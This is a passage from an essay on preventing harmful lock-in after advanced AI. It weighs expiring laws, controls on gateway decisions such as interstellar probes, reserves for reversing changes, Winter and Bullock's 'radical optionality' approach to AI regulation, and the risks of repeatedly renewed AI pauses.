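But war and commerce are poor tests of moral ideas. Slave traders made money for centuries, and their profits gave them a reason not to examine what they were doing. A quieter society might at least remove some of the rewards for convenient beliefs.

Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s, and the country still made at least one great advance in that time, though critics also cite it as having made none. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a tumour under general anaesthetic, about four decades before surgeons in the West used one. But the case partly supports the critics, because Hanaoka had studied European as well as Chinese medicine, and surgeons abroad did not learn from his success.

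MacAskill now prefers "viatopia", a broader idea that includes the long reflection as one version. He defines it in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* as a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that may be. He lists material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology among the things that would help a society whatever its aims. A viatopian society could keep growing while it reflected, so the stagnation objection mostly doesn't apply to it. The objection does apply to a guardian that enforced a tight limit on all cumulative change, since technology and trade would probably use up most of the limit.

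### Whose changes go ahead?

Unless the guardian forbids all change, it has to divide what it permits among countries. Suppose it allows the world 100 units of hard-to-reverse change each decade. If every member of the United Nations gets an equal share, India and the United States get about half a unit each. If shares follow population, India gets about 18 units and the United States 4. If they follow economic output, India gets about 4 and the United States about 26. Any of these rules would let some countries make sweeping changes while others had to wait. If countries could sell their shares, change would go to whoever could pay for it.

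In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggested that a reflecting world might need rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could dominate the others. To enforce such a rule, somebody would have to turn away migrants or limit births. People might also rush to move to a popular country before it reached its limit.

Keeping everything as it is would favour whoever is ahead now. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI becomes permanent property rights over the resources of space. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and a permanent underclass, though rich by today's standards, can never catch up.

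A body that can only veto a short list of acts is an unattractive target for capture. Giving it the power to decide which countries and industries could change would make it one of the most attractive targets in politics, and whoever captured it could use it to prevent any challenge.

### Laws that expire

Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to think harder about especially important choices. Several proposals stay within those limits and need much less authority than a general power over sequences of steps.

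One alternative is MacAskill's idea that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. Critics of a law normally need a majority to repeal it, but if it has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it. Forethought's essay on improving the future recommends this especially where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of space. Intelsat, the satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later, when the members had seen how the network worked.

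MacAskill adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would help if AI made society change much faster. For example, if the computation done each year doubles annually, a law set to last for twenty years' worth at the present rate would expire during the fifth year.

Expiry dates would work best against institutional drift. If the American minimum wage had been set to expire every ten years, Congress would have had to choose a new figure or openly keep the old one. But opponents of the minimum wage could have blocked renewal and left the country with no federal minimum. Expiry dates therefore suit rules that people could safely do without for a while.

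Renewal can also become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Such emergencies end after a year unless the president, who also holds the emergency powers, renews them. Every president since Carter has renewed this one.

A wider mandate would not cover sequences of steps that need no law. The Ithaca railway closed, and phosphorus built up in the lake, without any legislation. An expiry date on a licence to create digital minds would stop new ones from appearing, but the existing ones would remain.

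### Guarding a few gateways

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests blocking only the decisions most likely to entrench something, such as launching von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would build copies of themselves from materials they found on the way. The idea is attractive because many different sequences of steps lead to the same few decisions. The guardian would not need to know whether a country had gained its lead through trade, theft or forty years of small land grabs. It would only have to stop the launch that would make the lead permanent.

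MacAskill thinks advocates might get a suitable clause into a new space law or treaty quite easily, since few people care about the issue yet. The clause could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. A body enforcing the clause would need far less power than the night watchman, though it would still need some way to stop a country that launched anyway.

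However, the gateway might be in the wrong place. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever owned a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of solar collectors around the sun, would control the future. All the economic power on Earth could not compete with it. Its owner could dominate everyone else without sending anything to another star, so a rule about interstellar travel would come too late.

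A guardian could move the gateway earlier and control all self-replicating machines. If a one-tonne machine and all its copies each copied themselves once a year, there would be about a million tonnes of machinery after twenty years and a trillion after forty. Each year's copying would be the same kind of step as the last, so the best time to intervene is before the first machine starts. But an earlier gateway would cover more ordinary activity. Factories already make equipment for other factories, so somebody would have to decide how much human help a machine could receive and still count as self-replicating.

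Gateways are most useful against the last stage of resource capture. Some steps in the growth of digital minds might also serve as gateways, such as giving them the vote, which a legislature has to do openly. But controlling a gateway would not stop institutional drift, or a slow change in values that led everyone to agree to open it.

### Keeping the way back in repair

A society could maintain the means of returning to an earlier state instead of stopping people from moving away from it. Carpenters rebuild the wooden main buildings of the Ise shrine in Japan every twenty years on a neighbouring plot. The old buildings could last longer, but regular rebuilding lets experienced carpenters teach younger ones.

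Keeping copies also helps. A vault in the Norwegian Arctic stores duplicate seeds from crop collections around the world. When war in Syria cut scientists off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates in 2015. They grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco and later sent fresh seeds back to the vault.

Rival institutions can also preserve the ability to undo a change, because people who want to undo it need help from somebody with power. MacAskill proposes that armed forces buy their AI from several companies and that more than one branch of government oversee its use. He also suggests that democratic allies of the United States take on more of the supply chain for advanced chips, so that no single country ends up with all the power. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is already building plants in Germany and Japan.

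These measures would be most effective where steps depend on one another, as with the midwifery schools. A small reserve of teachers would have kept all three closures reversible. Rival institutions would also make resource capture harder, because somebody would still be able to resist it. But people can lose the wish to reverse a change while they still have the means. The village school still had its old textbooks when parents stopped wanting lessons in the minority language. Some changes also grow too large for any reserve to reverse. A seed vault, for example, cannot bring back a whole way of farming.

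A government or foundation can start this work alone, without forbidding anyone anything. It must then keep paying for the reserve through decades when it seems useless and a finance minister looking for savings may want to cut it. It must also choose what to preserve. For example, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the smallpox virus, but most people would not want anyone to maintain the ability to bring the disease back.

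### Preparing to regulate AI

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply a similar idea to AI. They think AI could plausibly transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years, but that nobody can predict what risks it will bring. They also expect governments to need years to build the capacity to regulate it well. They therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost any amount of money preparing to regulate later.

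Under this plan, AI companies would report on their most advanced models, and the law would protect employees who warned the government of dangers. Governments would test models themselves, help companies guard against theft, and hire far more experts. They might also have a "reserve corps" of outside specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock argue that this would hardly slow innovation. A reporting rule that the US government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

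They also want rules that officials can update. A 2024 Californian bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the base model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have had to pass another law to change the $100 million threshold.

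For the same reason, Winter and Bullock opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws soon. Keeping the states' powers preserves rival institutions that can act when Congress doesn't.

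Radical optionality is a good answer to part of Collingridge's dilemma, because officials would already have information and expertise when the need for regulation became clear. It would help most against a sequence of steps that governments want to stop but don't understand, and less against changes that nobody reports. A reader commenting at AI Frontiers points out that a million small automated decisions can add up without anyone deciding to act. An AI system ranks one applicant 47th instead of 12th, and another charges 0.4 per cent more for a loan. Nobody sues over either, and developers train the next system on the results as normal data. Regulators could require companies to report such patterns, but the proposal concentrates on dangers to public safety and national security from the most advanced models.

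Another reader adds that regulators must be able to reconstruct how an AI system reached its decisions, because an option to intervene is of little use once the evidence is gone.

Governments could also misuse what they build, and Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise that they won't. He and Winter left wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them to entrench itself. That restraint seems wise, but governments would then have to seek some powers later, perhaps from a legislature that AI companies had learned to influence by then. Waiting to regulate keeps the government's options open only if the companies do not become too powerful to regulate in the meantime.

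### Can a pause grow without becoming a regime?

MacAskill argues in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) that small steps can prolong reflection as well as tyranny. If the country that leads in AI pauses development of the most advanced systems for a month, its leaders may then decide they need another month, and later several more. A month is much easier to agree on than decades, and the country might be able to pause that long on its own without losing its lead. Its leaders would also make each decision with newer information and better AI advice than the last.

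He gives a second example, in which all countries send representatives to a convention that has one month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. They could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then renegotiate. The process might take months or thousands of years, depending on how long people needed. Reflection could deepen in the same way if leaders who thought a little about their values realised that they should think much more.

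Repeatedly extending a mandate looks uncomfortably like the "lock-in escape velocity" that MacAskill fears in rulers. If a pause has a 90 per cent chance of being renewed each month, it lasts ten months on average. If each month also makes the next renewal sufficiently more likely, the pause may never end. One reader makes this criticism of the convention, whose constitutions could bind the world first for a month, then for a year, and then for longer. Another reader worries that supporters of rapid AI development will refuse even a short pause if they expect it to be extended.

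The critic of the convention also sees that rulers who entrench themselves keep the same aims and gain more power to pursue them, whereas people who reflect may change their aims, and might decide after a month that they have thought enough. This fits the definition of lock-in from Finnveden and colleagues, which depends on what an observer can predict. An observer can predict more and more about a society whose rulers keep extending their power. If people are really reflecting, their conclusions should still be hard to predict after many extensions.

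However, the reflection itself can become the predictable outcome. Officials who run a pause may come to depend on it for their jobs, and people may get used to it, as Hanson feared. Computing power may also accumulate until ending the pause seems too dangerous. MacAskill wants viatopia to preserve options but also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. Some stability is necessary, since otherwise the first impatient government could end the reflection for everyone, but a ruler could give the same reason for securing his own position.

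The good intentions of the people in charge are therefore not enough to separate the two. Better signs are whether ending the arrangement is getting harder, whether its opponents can still organise, and whether any participants still change their minds. The people who run the pause should not decide whether to renew it. Requiring a large majority to end the pause would let a small group keep it going for ever, while requiring one to renew it would let a small group end it, and somebody may then do something irreversible. A simple majority vote at each renewal avoids both extremes, though it would not protect a minority that was right.

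Even a well-designed pause helps only if people use the time well. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai asks about an AI pause, "until when, and for what purpose?" He thinks the deeper problem is that humans are not safe enough to build or oversee powerful AI, and that more time to think will not by itself correct this. If he is right, people might renew a pause repeatedly and still make the same mistakes they made early on.
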